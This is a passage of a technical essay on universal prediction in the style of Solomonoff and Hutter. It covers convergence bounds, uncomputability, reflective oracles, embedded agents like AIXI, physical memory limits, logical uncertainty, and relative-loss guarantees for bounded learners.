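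No other weights that a short program could compute improve the bound by more than a constant. Any bound must also depend to some extent on complexity. There are $2^k$ sequences that begin with $k$ arbitrary bits and then continue with zeros forever, and most of them have a complexity of roughly $k$. Averaged over all of them, any method of guessing gets half of the first $k$ bits wrong.

The bound also allows some odd forecasts. After $n$ heads in a row, the probability that $M$ gives to tails is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. This is higher when $n$ has a short description, so $M$ gives tails a higher probability after exactly $2^{20}$ heads than after a typical number of similar size. Hutter admits that this looks strange but doesn't think it's completely absurd, since software engineers did worry about 1 January 2000. The probabilities of tails over all time have a finite sum, so $M$ can't give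 tails a high probability too often.

The weights depend on which universal machine the learner uses. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator is added, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the translator's length. With a 1,000-bit translator, the bound changes by at most 693 nats. But on a contrived machine, "ten heads and then tails forever" can have a shorter program than "heads forever", and a learner that uses this machine will predict tails after ten heads. Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests making the sequence long by starting it with all existing scientific knowledge. The choice of machine matters less in the long run because, if the data come from a computable distribution, predictors built on any two machines both converge to it.

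### Environments that no program computes

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable, so no program can print their digits. A coin whose bias is one of these numbers is not on Solomonoff's list, so the learner is misspecified. Hutter shows that the learner still predicts such a coin well.

The argument applies dominance to a predictor instead of to the truth. A learner with a uniform prior over the bias predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, a formula known as Laplace's rule. The rule is easy to program even though it covers every bias, computable or not. It is therefore one of the hypotheses in the universal mixture. Call it ρ. For any true distribution μ whatever,

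$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi_U)\;\le\; D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)+K(\rho)\ln 2.$$

Suppose that Laplace's rule takes 100 bits to program, and that the true bias is an uncomputable number very close to 2/3. After a million tosses, Laplace's rule has lost at most about 6.7 nats compared with someone who knows the bias. The universal learner has lost at most 69 nats more than Laplace's rule, for a total of at most about 76 nats.

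The same inequality holds for any computable ρ. If some computable predictor's extra loss per symbol goes to zero, so does the universal mixture's. The truth can therefore be missing from the list, as long as the list contains something that predicts well. This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because the total extra loss can now grow without limit, as it does for the coin, and only the average error is guaranteed to go to zero.

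In some environments, no computable predictor does well. Suppose an environment replays a recorded, endless sequence of fair coin tosses. The true distribution gives each recorded symbol a probability of 1. With probability 1 the record has no pattern that a program could exploit, so the universal learner does no better in the long run than forecasting 1/2. Its loss stays at about ln 2 nats per symbol, and no computable predictor does better.

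### Why no computable predictor covers the list

Nobody can calculate the universal mixture. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output begins with $x$, and the running total rises towards $M(x)$. But a program that has printed nothing so far might still print $x$ later, so there is no way to know how much further the total will rise. A prediction is even harder to calculate because it is the ratio of two such totals. Its estimate can fall as well as rise, and although it eventually settles, there is no way to know when it has done so.

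A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies that no cleverer construction could avoid this. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor before each symbol and choosing whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, or heads if there is a tie. The sequence is computable, since a program for it needs only the predictor's program and a few extra lines. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its probability for the first $n$ symbols is at most $2^{-n}$, and its probability for the whole sequence is zero.

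The construction produces a very simple sequence when applied to Laplace's rule. The rule starts at 1/2, a tie, so the first symbol is heads. The rule then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is tails. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the next symbol is heads. The sequence alternates forever, but the forecasts of Laplace's rule never reflect this pattern. After 1,000 tosses it has lost 696 nats, slightly more than the 693 lost by a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2. The universal learner loses at most ln 2 times the length of a program that prints alternating symbols.

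If a computer can only approximate a predictor's probabilities, it cannot detect exact ties. Hutter therefore computes each forecast to within a small error ε. The predictor then gives each symbol that appears a probability of at most 1/2 + ε, and its probability for the whole sequence is still zero. So no computable predictor satisfies the dominance inequality for every computable distribution.

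Putnam's construction doesn't defeat the universal mixture in this way. Someone could define a sequence by always choosing the next symbol to which $M$ assigns the lower probability, but no program could print that sequence, so it isn't on the list. The mixture can cover everything computable only because it is itself uncomputable. Lengthening the list doesn't remove this gap between the predictor and the class it covers. Hutter also considers limit-computable distributions, for which a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values without ever signalling that they have settled. No limit-computable predictor dominates all of these. Levin's semimeasures are an exception, because the mixture over all of them is itself one of them.

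### Approximations that need not agree

Defenders of universal prediction often make two claims that conflict. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter much because predictors built on different machines converge. The second is that the mixture can be what Solomonoff called a "gold standard", which people approximate in practice. Hutter counts ordinary file compressors and priors that penalize slow programs among the approximations.

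Any approximation that someone can run is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that same sequence positive probability. If the data then follow the sequence, the two never come to agree. Suppose one learner uses Laplace's rule, and another splits its weight equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. After ten alternating tosses, the second learner's odds for alternation are 2,772 to 1, and it gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.9998, while the first learner gives it 1/2. As the pattern continues, the second learner's probability that it will last forever approaches 1, while the first learner's stays at 0. This is the polarization that Nielsen and Stewart described, and the second learner gave this outcome a probability of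 at least 1/2 from the beginning.

Someone who wants both replies could require all acceptable approximations to assign positive probability to the same events. But then they would all rule out the same computable sequences before any data arrive. That is a substantive assumption about the world beyond computability, the kind that universal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, a learner could treat the numbers it computes as rough estimates of its real beliefs, which are those of the uncomputable mixture. It is hard to see what would make those a physical learner's real beliefs, since nothing in the learner calculates them or acts on them.

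The dilemma undermines the claim that a single predictor can be both universal and usable, but approximations can still be useful in a particular environment. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true distribution, the ordinary theorem applies to each, so both converge to the truth and to each other. However, the environment's being computable is not enough to guarantee this condition.

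### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Even the exact mixture converges only with probability 1, so it may fail to converge on a set of sequences with total probability 0. One might still hope that it converges on every sequence that looks typical of the true distribution.

Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness makes this precise. A sequence is random for μ if it passes every test of typicality that a program could carry out, including the law of large numbers. In an equivalent form due to Levin, there must be some constant $c$ such that

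$$M(x)\;\le\; c\,\mu(x)$$

for every initial segment $x$ of the sequence. Someone who used $M$ to bet against the odds implied by μ could therefore never multiply their money by more than $c$. The sequences that satisfy this definition have a combined probability of 1. Since the definition refers to $M$ itself, it was natural to expect $M$ to converge on all of them, and a standard textbook contained a proof, which turned out to be wrong.

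Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that the expectation fails for some universal predictors. They construct a sequence that is random for the fair coin, along with a special semimeasure. For any universal predictor, either its own forecasts or those of an equal mixture of it and the special semimeasure fail to converge on that sequence. The mixture is also universal, because it still gives positive weight to everything on the list. So at least one universal predictor keeps making forecasts that differ from 1/2 by more than some fixed amount, even though the sequence has no detectable pattern.

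They left open whether every universal predictor has this fault. They also built a predictor that does converge on every random sequence of every computable distribution, but it isn't universal. The result matters mainly for proofs about individual sequences. The failures have probability zero, so they don't affect the bound on expected errors, and a learner watching a real coin won't encounter one.

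### Worlds that contain the learner

Solomonoff's list covers computable environments, and an environment that contains an uncomputable learner isn't one of them. This is a problem for AIXI, an idealized agent Hutter proposed in 2000, which predicts the consequences of its actions with a universal mixture and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The mixture is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's choices are not lower semicomputable. If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment on its list and the convergence theorem doesn't apply to either of them.

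Limiting the agents to smaller lists doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies that the other might be using. Ann works out her best strategy given her beliefs about Bob, but it may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and so does his best strategy, which may not be on Ann's list. If she adds it, her best strategy changes too. They need a pair of lists for which each player's best strategy is already on the other's list. Finding a large class of environments with this property is the grain of truth problem.

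The requirement can be contradictory if strategies are deterministic. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, Ann would copy Bob and Bob would do the opposite of Ann, which is impossible for any pair of choices. The contradiction disappears if each shows heads with probability 1/2. Each can then know the other's exact probabilities without gaining an advantage, so neither has a reason to change.

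Reflective oracles extend this solution to programs in general. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Answering questions about programs that use an ordinary oracle requires a more powerful oracle, which creates a hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than a given threshold $q$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $q$ and no if it is below $q$. If the probability equals $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

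The randomness is necessary because a program can query the oracle about its own output and then contradict the answer. Suppose a program queries whether its probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so the answer is wrong again. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random.

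Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that a single oracle, called a reflective oracle, can answer all such questions consistently. Researchers then replaced AIXI's list of environments with a list of programs that can consult this oracle. An agent with access to the oracle can calculate its mixture over these programs and its best response, so the agent is one of the programs on the list. A world with several such agents is also on the list, and the convergence theorem applies to it.

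Putnam's construction no longer works. A program designed to output the symbol the agent considers less likely has to query the oracle for the agent's forecast. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the program's next symbol is certain and the agent makes a large error. The bound on total error allows only finitely many large errors, so eventually the forecast is always 1/2. The oracle then answers at random, so the program's symbols are effectively coin tosses and the forecast is correct.

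No program can serve as a reflective oracle, though Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that one is limit-computable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) regard this as an advantage over the original AIXI, since it gives an algorithm whose output improves the longer it runs, but they consider it a serious limitation that the agent is still computationally unbounded. The algorithm comes with no bound on how long it must run before its answers are right. Reflective oracles show that a learner can consistently include itself among its hypotheses, but not that a learner with fixed memory and time can.

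### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it models. A simple way to include the agent in its own model is to write its actions and observations as one alternating sequence and apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

They show that its predictions can fail in a trivial environment, where each observation repeats the action just taken, so every second bit of the sequence copies the bit before it. For some sequences of actions, the agent's probability for the correct copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the entire run of observations, given the actions, goes to zero. These action sequences must be uncomputable, because otherwise the whole alternating sequence would be computable and the agent would learn it. AIXI does learn this environment, because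 it assigns weights to rules for the observations alone, and the copying rule keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

The semimeasure shortfall causes this failure. If the agent rescales its forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1, its probability for the correct copy converges to 1 for any sequence of actions. The same holds in every deterministic computable environment. So in the failing case, the missing probability was going to the possibility that the sequence would end, not to the wrong symbol. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works when the environment is random, but they leave the question open.

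Their negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, because the agent's own choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about those choices. A real joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce a bad sequence, so they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its actions and observations together, but they ensure that the agent's set of hypotheses includes the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a universe, a single distribution over both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs on what it did as well as on what it saw, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated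 agents, so the universal prior gives it more weight. An agent that believes it is playing against a copy of itself will treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

Their convergence theorem is a direct application of Blackwell and Dubins's, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mixture dominates the true universe. This assumption is stranger here than it was for the coin. A coin's bias doesn't depend on what the learner believes, but the true universe includes the agent's behaviour, which depends on its plans and therefore on its prior. Changing the prior to include the truth can therefore change the truth, as it did for Ann and Bob. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition with reflective oracles, and also with a new construction that they prove exists, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor that the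 programs on its own list can use to make their predictions.

Even then, the agent's predictions converge for what happens under its actual behaviour, but its beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently may never improve. Suppose an agent can open either of two doors each day and is convinced that the second one leads to disaster. It always opens the first door, and correctly predicts both its own choice and what it finds there. If there is a prize behind the second door, the agent never discovers it, even though its beliefs have merged with the truth about everything that occurs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic behaviour, however poor, there are beliefs that make the behaviour look optimal and that the agent's experience never contradicts. They conclude that agents must explore enough to test such beliefs, and that the ordinary value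 of gaining information often isn't enough to motivate a test the agent expects to be catastrophic.

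## The case that an agent inside the world cannot rely on convergence

Reflective oracles let a learner include itself among its hypotheses, but only by giving it unlimited computing power. Physical learners have limited computing power, and some researchers think this puts the convergence theorems out of their reach. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent is a physical part of the environment it is trying to predict.
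2. Its memory and computing power are a tiny part of what the environment contains.
3. The theorems cover a learner only if it gives positive weight to the true distribution and works out the probabilities that its hypotheses assign to the observations.
4. Storing the true distribution, or working out its consequences, takes more memory or time than such a small part of the environment has.

The conclusion is that either the theorems' condition fails for the agent, or it holds and the agent can't make use of it.

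The first two premises are hard to dispute. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) bases them on physics: any possible agent has finite memory, computes at a finite rate, and receives information through a channel of finite capacity, so it can't keep a one-to-one copy of the world. The third premise comes from the dominance proof. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which combines a claim about storage with a claim about calculation.

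MIRI supports both claims by comparing an embedded agent with one that is larger than its environment, like Alexei with his video game. The larger agent can consider every possible course of action and, if it is uncertain, keep every possible environment in mind. An embedded agent can't straightforwardly do either. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant call larger agents "dualistic" because the theory treats them as made of different and more powerful stuff than the world they observe.

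### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar concern in the 1950s, in the book that gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms. In Savage's theory, a person makes a single decision that provides for every contingency. Savage associated this with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "Cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses these proverbs to define a world as small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

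Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, recommends "artificially confining attention" to a world small enough to apply the proverb "Look before you leap". He could not state rules for choosing such a world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his own theory outside a small world. Binmore explains that the axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. To reach a consistent prior, the person has to imagine each piece of evidence that might arrive, compare their gut reaction to it with their other beliefs, and adjust until everything fits. Savage revised his answers in this way after the economist Maurice Allais got him to give some that violated the axioms.

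In a large world, nobody can finish this process. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, whom no one would blame for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. When something happens that a person has not thought through, they would be foolish not to reconsider their beliefs, and the new beliefs need not be the ones Bayes' rule would produce from the old.

This weakens the convergence guarantee but doesn't remove it. Suppose a learner thinks of the true distribution only after 10,000 symbols and then gives it a weight of 1/1,024. If the learner follows Bayes' rule from then on, dominance holds and its further expected loss is at most 6.93 nats. A learner that keeps meeting bridges it hasn't thought about may never reach such a point.

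*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) makes Savage's distinction a matter of degree by dividing the number of possible truths, $N$, by the learner's number of memory states, $M$. If $N/M$ is small, the world is small, and the best bounded learner behaves almost like a Bayesian. The physical size of the environment matters only if it increases the number of possibilities that the learner has to tell apart. A coin contains more than $10^{22}$ atoms, but the two-coin problem has only two possible truths, so for a learner with 10 bits of memory (1,024 states), $N/M$ is 1/512.

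### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards how to act. They set out the big world hypothesis in a 2024 workshop paper, and Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) lists an earlier talk on it by Javed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis about agents that face tasks they did not train on, quotes their definition: in many decision problems, the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". It can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the value or best action for every state, so it has to make good decisions with a limited understanding.

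Javed and Sutton argue that more powerful computers won't let agents catch up with the world, because the world becomes more complex too. Better hardware produces more detailed sensor data, which are harder to simulate. According to an estimate in the thesis, a smartphone camera can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. More computing power also puts more complex agents into the world, and each agent has to predict the others. A player can model a beginner at the board game Go as moving more or less at random, but modeling AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, would require reproducing its complicated strategy.

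The Go example shows that an opponent can be hard to predict without being hard to describe. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training determine its strategy. If a short program generated those numbers, the whole description could be fairly short. Anyone with that description could work out AlphaZero's moves, but only by repeating the training.

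The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and inferred that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, large models might eventually simulate the world well enough for most purposes. The thesis leaves the choice between the hypotheses to the reader, but predicts that the world will stay big in the short run and probably shrink in the long run.

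The two hypotheses are compatible. Models could grow alike while all leaving out most of the world, and models that learn from similar data could share the same mistakes. Javed and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they still argue that any approximation of the world needs continuous updating.

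### How much fits in a memory

Suppose a world has 300 parts, each either on or off. It has $2^{300}$ possible states, so a table with one entry per state needs about 2 × $10^{90}$ entries. *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates that all the matter and energy in the observable universe could register about $10^{90}$ bits, which is about half of what the table would need even at one bit per entry. The estimate rises to $10^{120}$ bits if gravity can also store information.

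For something the size of a brain, Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, cites another of Lloyd's results, a limit of $10^{31}$ bits for any device with a mass of 1 kilogram and a volume of 1 litre. A human brain is only slightly larger. Its actual memory must be far below the limit, which applies to matter in conditions that no brain would survive. The table shows how many on-off parts each memory could cover with one bit per state:

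| Memory | Bits | On-off parts covered |
|---|---|---|
| One computer in 2002 (Lloyd's deliberately high guess) | $10^{12}$ | about 40 |
| All computers in 2002 (same guess) | $10^{21}$ | about 70 |
| Physical limit for 1 kilogram and 1 litre | $10^{31}$ | about 103 |
| Observable universe, without gravity | $10^{90}$ | about 299 |
| Observable universe, with gravity | $10^{120}$ | about 399 |

Each extra part doubles the length of the table, so a table that used the entire universe for storage could cover only ten times as many parts as one stored on a single computer. Computing time is limited too. Omohundro says the visible universe could have performed $10^{122}$ operations since the big bang, but trying every combination of 500 bits one at a time would take 3 × $10^{150}$.

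Lloyd's figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. A brain-sized device at its physical limit could hold at most one part in $10^{59}$ of the bits required, so no agent could simulate the universe in full detail.

An agent may be able to store the true distribution even if it can't store the full table of probabilities. Most things that people know can be written down far more briefly than in a table. If the 300 parts are independent fair coins, the sentence "each part is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others" gives the probability of all 2 × $10^{90}$ states. A learner with $b$ bits can represent at most $2^b$ different hypotheses, so it can't represent nearly all the possible ways of filling in the table, but the true one may be among the few that have short descriptions.

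### An automaton inside the Game of Life

Other researchers have limited the agent's memory from outside, for example by capping what it can store. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the fact that the agent is part of its environment. They define a class of environments that can contain agents and prove what any agent inside them lacks.

Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all update together in steps. A black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black. A white cell turns black if exactly three of its neighbours are black. All other cells are white at the next step.

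This environment has the two properties that the definition requires. It is universal because some starting patterns behave as a general-purpose computer, so the grid can run any program, including an agent. It is local because every cell follows the same rule and responds only to a finite neighborhood. Locality means that an agent can occupy a limited region, and that predicting further ahead requires information from further away. A cell's color one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead on 25, and 100 steps ahead on 40,401.

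An embedded agent consists of three groups of cells. One group holds its internal state θ, which includes everything it remembers. Another receives an input $x$ from the surrounding grid, and a third displays an output $y$. At each step of the agent's operation,

$$y=g(x,\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad\theta'=u(x,\theta),$$

where $g$ is the agent's rule for acting, $u$ is its rule for learning, and θ′ is its next internal state. The grid's own dynamics carry out both rules, and one step for the agent may take $k$ steps of the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues assume that during those $k$ steps nothing outside the input cells can affect the internal state.

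They prove that the agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, but the agent sees only part of the state. Here the state is the whole grid, and the agent sees only its input cells. Their definition allows any finite number of black cells on the infinite grid, so the set of possible states is countably infinite.

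The agent, by contrast, has finite capacity. With 100 internal cells, it has at most $2^{100}$ memory states. If its input stays the same, it must eventually return to an earlier memory state and repeat itself from there. It is therefore a finite-state machine in a world that can run any program, and it can never produce some input-output sequences. It also can't be arbitrarily small or fast, so it can't observe the grid in full detail or keep up with it step by step.

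These limits can take a very long time to matter. No agent with a finite memory can predict the counting machine (01, 001, 0001 and so on) perfectly forever, because the runs of zeros become too long to count. But two 30-bit counters, one for the length of the run and one for the position in it, are enough for runs of up to a billion zeros. At a billion symbols per second, the agent would take about 18 years to get through those runs. With two 100-bit counters, it could run for much longer than the present age of the universe before making its first mistake.

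Lewandowski and colleagues also prove a result about what they call interactivity, which is the difference between two Kolmogorov complexities:

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}).$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour given its past. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. The highest interactivity an agent can reach is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of that capacity minus a constant. The paper then replaces complexity with the agent's own prediction errors, and shows that an agent seeking to maximize this version does worse if it stops learning.

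That last result doesn't show that an embedded agent can't converge. The measure compares an agent that keeps learning with a copy that has stopped, so an agent with nothing left to learn scores zero by definition. An agent whose only goal is accurate prediction has no reason to seek out a future it can't yet predict.

### Laws short enough to store

The Game of Life also illustrates the best objection to the argument. Its rule can be written as a table of 512 bits, one for each pattern of 9 cells, which an agent on an infinite grid could easily store. The bound in the theorem for universal prediction depends on the length of the shortest program for the environment, not on the environment's size. If our own universe has short laws, a small agent could store those too.

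The agent's presence in the world does not rule this out either. A program can print its own source code, so an agent can contain a full description of the rules it runs on. MIRI argues that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself, and that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This is true of a complete copy of the agent's current state, but not of a description of its rules.

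Demski and Garrabrant accept the objection as far as storage goes, but reply that knowing the physics and the initial conditions isn't enough. A Bayesian, by definition, knows the consequences of everything it believes, and a small agent can't work them all out. They call uncertainty about these consequences logical uncertainty. An agent could be certain which mathematical description fits its universe and still be uncertain about most of what that description implies.

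For example, suppose a lamp is lit on day $n$ if the $2^n$-th binary digit of π is 1. A learner gives weight 1/2 to this rule and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the lamp follows a fair coin. If the learner is an exact Bayesian, its total extra loss over all time is at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

A real learner can check the rule against the early days. After 50 days on which the lamp fits the rule, the odds in favour of the rule are $2^{50}$ to 1, or about a million billion to 1. But on day 100 the learner needs digit number $10^{30}$, and known methods take at least roughly that many steps to find it. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. The learner is practically certain of the right law, but it can't forecast better than 1/2. From then on it loses 0.693 nats every day, which is the most the exact Bayesian could lose in total. It also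 can't update on what it sees, because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a probability that the learner hasn't calculated.

Savage acknowledges this problem in *Foundations of Statistics*, pointing out that someone who believed everything implied by the axioms of mathematics would not need to study mathematics and could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand.

MIRI explains why a learner runs into trouble if it treats mathematical facts as further evidence and updates a prior over them whenever it proves something. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable distribution is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory. Any prior the learner can compute therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and as proofs come in, its beliefs can swing wildly without settling on reasonable estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical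 induction as an alternative. It requires only that beliefs resist exploitation by bets based on parts of mathematics that are quick to compute, rather than by every system of bets.

The lamp is an extreme case, because knowing a digit of π roughly is no help. Much of the physical world is easier to approximate. For example, someone who can't track even one molecule of a gas can still predict the gas's pressure. So how much an agent loses by being unable to calculate exactly depends on whether the consequences that matter to it can be approximated well, and the size argument doesn't establish whether they can.

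### Knowing the starting state and one's place in it

An agent can't predict anything from laws alone, because it also needs to know the state they apply to. In the Game of Life, the rules determine the next pattern from the present one, and a random pattern of a million cells takes about a million bits to describe. If our universe started in a state with no short description, an agent that stored all the laws would still lack most of the information it needs for an exact prediction.

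The true distribution can avoid this problem by not specifying the starting state. The hypothesis "each cell is black at the start with probability 1/2, and then the rule applies" is short, and it assigns a probability to every sequence of observations. If the starting state was in fact random in this way, the learning problem is realizable. The difficulty is then calculation rather than storage. The exact probability that a given cell is black after 100 steps is an average over all the starting patterns that could affect it. There are $2^{40{,}401}$ of these, a number with more than 12,000 digits. A learner could get a good estimate from a thousand random patterns, except that it also has to account for what it has already seen. After 50 observations, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, only about one random pattern in $2^{50}$ will match them all.

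The agent also needs to know where in the world it is. A complete history of the universe, seen from outside, doesn't show which events are the agent's own observations. MIRI calls learning a model of the world that includes the learner "naturalized induction". It describes one possible structure for this, in which the agent knows itself through introspection, has hypotheses about what the universe is like, and uses a "bridging hypothesis" to connect the two. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this three-part structure is right, and doubt that babies learn this way.

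Storing a location that picks out one of $10^{120}$ places takes only about 399 bits, which adds at most 276 nats to the universal predictor's bound. Finding the right location is much harder, because the agent would have to calculate what an observer would see at each candidate place and compare that with its own experience.

So the fourth premise is weak as a claim about storage, because the laws, a distribution over starting states and an address might all fit into a modest memory, and the theorem's condition would then hold. The premise is much stronger as a claim about calculation, because the convergence bound applies to the exact mixture, and an agent that can't compute it has no guarantee that its actual forecasts will satisfy the bound.

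### Whether a theory has to be runnable

Defenders of the theorems can reply that nobody meant to run the exact calculation. In an argument imagined by Demski and Garrabrant, a programmer complains that a theorist's model would be far too slow, and the theorist answers that the aim is to understand something that will also matter for the programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they object to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, because its unlimited computing power makes it too different from the agents they want to understand. We may learn from AIXI about agents that roughly follow Bayes' rule over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also faces other kinds of problems.

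One commenter on MIRI's essay goes further, arguing that ideal theories of this type can't guide embedded agents at all. The ideal rule is to search through every strategy an agent could carry out and follow whichever strategy the evidence favors. No real agent could carry out that search, so the rule is not itself one of those strategies. Any good method an agent can use, including averaging models or preferring simple ones, is already part of a strategy that an agent could carry out. The ideal theory adds only the benefit of doing these things in a way that no agent can. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weights their advice by their records, but the strong player isn't even approximately following that procedure.

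Another reader objects that Solomonoff's predictor averages hypotheses and doesn't choose among strategies. This weakens the argument only slightly, since each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it has predicted. The same reader has a better reply, which is that engineers often start from an ideal and add assumptions until it becomes practical. For example, working out how a depth camera is moving is very hard in general, but it takes little computation if the programmer assumes that most of the difference between two images comes from simple changes such as rotation and shifting. If the system then fails, the programmer can look for the fault among the added assumptions.

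A third reader points to minimax search, which plays chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No computer could complete the search, but programs play well by looking a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. The ideal search seems to have led to a useful design.

The critic replies that many different procedures become perfect in the limit, so the limit can't explain why some of them work well when stopped early. Two infinite series for π illustrate this. The first ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … give 3.042, while the first ten terms of 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − … give 3.1418. Both series converge to π, 3.14159…, but only the second is useful to someone who must stop after ten terms.

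This reply refutes the expectation that a program will predict well merely because it would become an exact Bayesian with unlimited resources. The ideal is still useful, since nobody could measure the error in either sum without knowing what π is. Hutter's bound can serve as a similar standard for a learner with a thousand bits of memory, but how close the learner comes to it depends on how it uses those bits.

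## The case for aiming at less than the truth

A bounded learner may be unable to match the true distribution, or even to tell how far off it is. It can still have guarantees relative to a standard other than the truth. The simplest is Sterkenburg's optimality, which requires only that a learner do nearly as well as the best predictor in some pool. Every Bayesian mixture meets this requirement.

### Keeping up with the best hypothesis

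The proof is the dominance argument with the true distribution left out. Dominance holds for every hypothesis ν with prior weight $w_\nu$, so for every sequence $x$,

$$\xi(x)\ge w_\nu\,\nu(x),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad -\ln\xi(x)\;\le\;-\ln\nu(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

The learner's total log loss therefore never exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in its class by more than ln(1/$w_\nu$). The convergence proof then averaged over the sequences that μ produces. This bound doesn't depend on that average or on μ, so it holds even if an adversary writes the sequence while watching the forecasts. MIRI suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts. Whenever an expert predicts better than the learner, the learner gives that expert more weight, and it ends up copying the expert before its total loss is ln(1/$w_\nu$) greater than the expert's.

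The experts in the universal mixture are all the computable predictors. MIRI therefore thinks Solomonoff's list should be read as an assumption about the prediction methods we might use instead of the mixture, not as an assumption that the universe is computable. If people can reason only in ways a computer could imitate, no human forecaster can beat the mixture by more than a constant, whatever the universe is like.

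Suppose the environment that replays a recorded sequence of fair coin tosses now shows each toss twice. The recording is as patternless as before, but a short program can give heads probability 1/2 on the first showing of each toss and predict the second with certainty. If the program is 100 bits long, the universal learner's total loss exceeds the program's by at most about 69 nats. Averaged over possible recordings, no predictor can lose less than the program's ln 2 nats on each first showing. The program loses nothing on the repeats, so the learner's average total loss on them is at most about 69 nats, however long the recording is.

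This guarantee covers predictions but not actions. A rival forecaster would have seen the same sequence, so the comparison is fair, but a rival that acted differently might have seen a different one. MIRI notes that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. A learner with low relative loss can also have beliefs that oscillate or are miscalibrated.

A more basic objection is that keeping up with the best hypothesis is worth little if all the hypotheses are bad. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3, and the tosses alternate between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, each hypothesis has a log loss of 752 nats, and so does the learner's mixture of them. Ignoring the data and always predicting 1/2 would have given a loss of only 693 nats.

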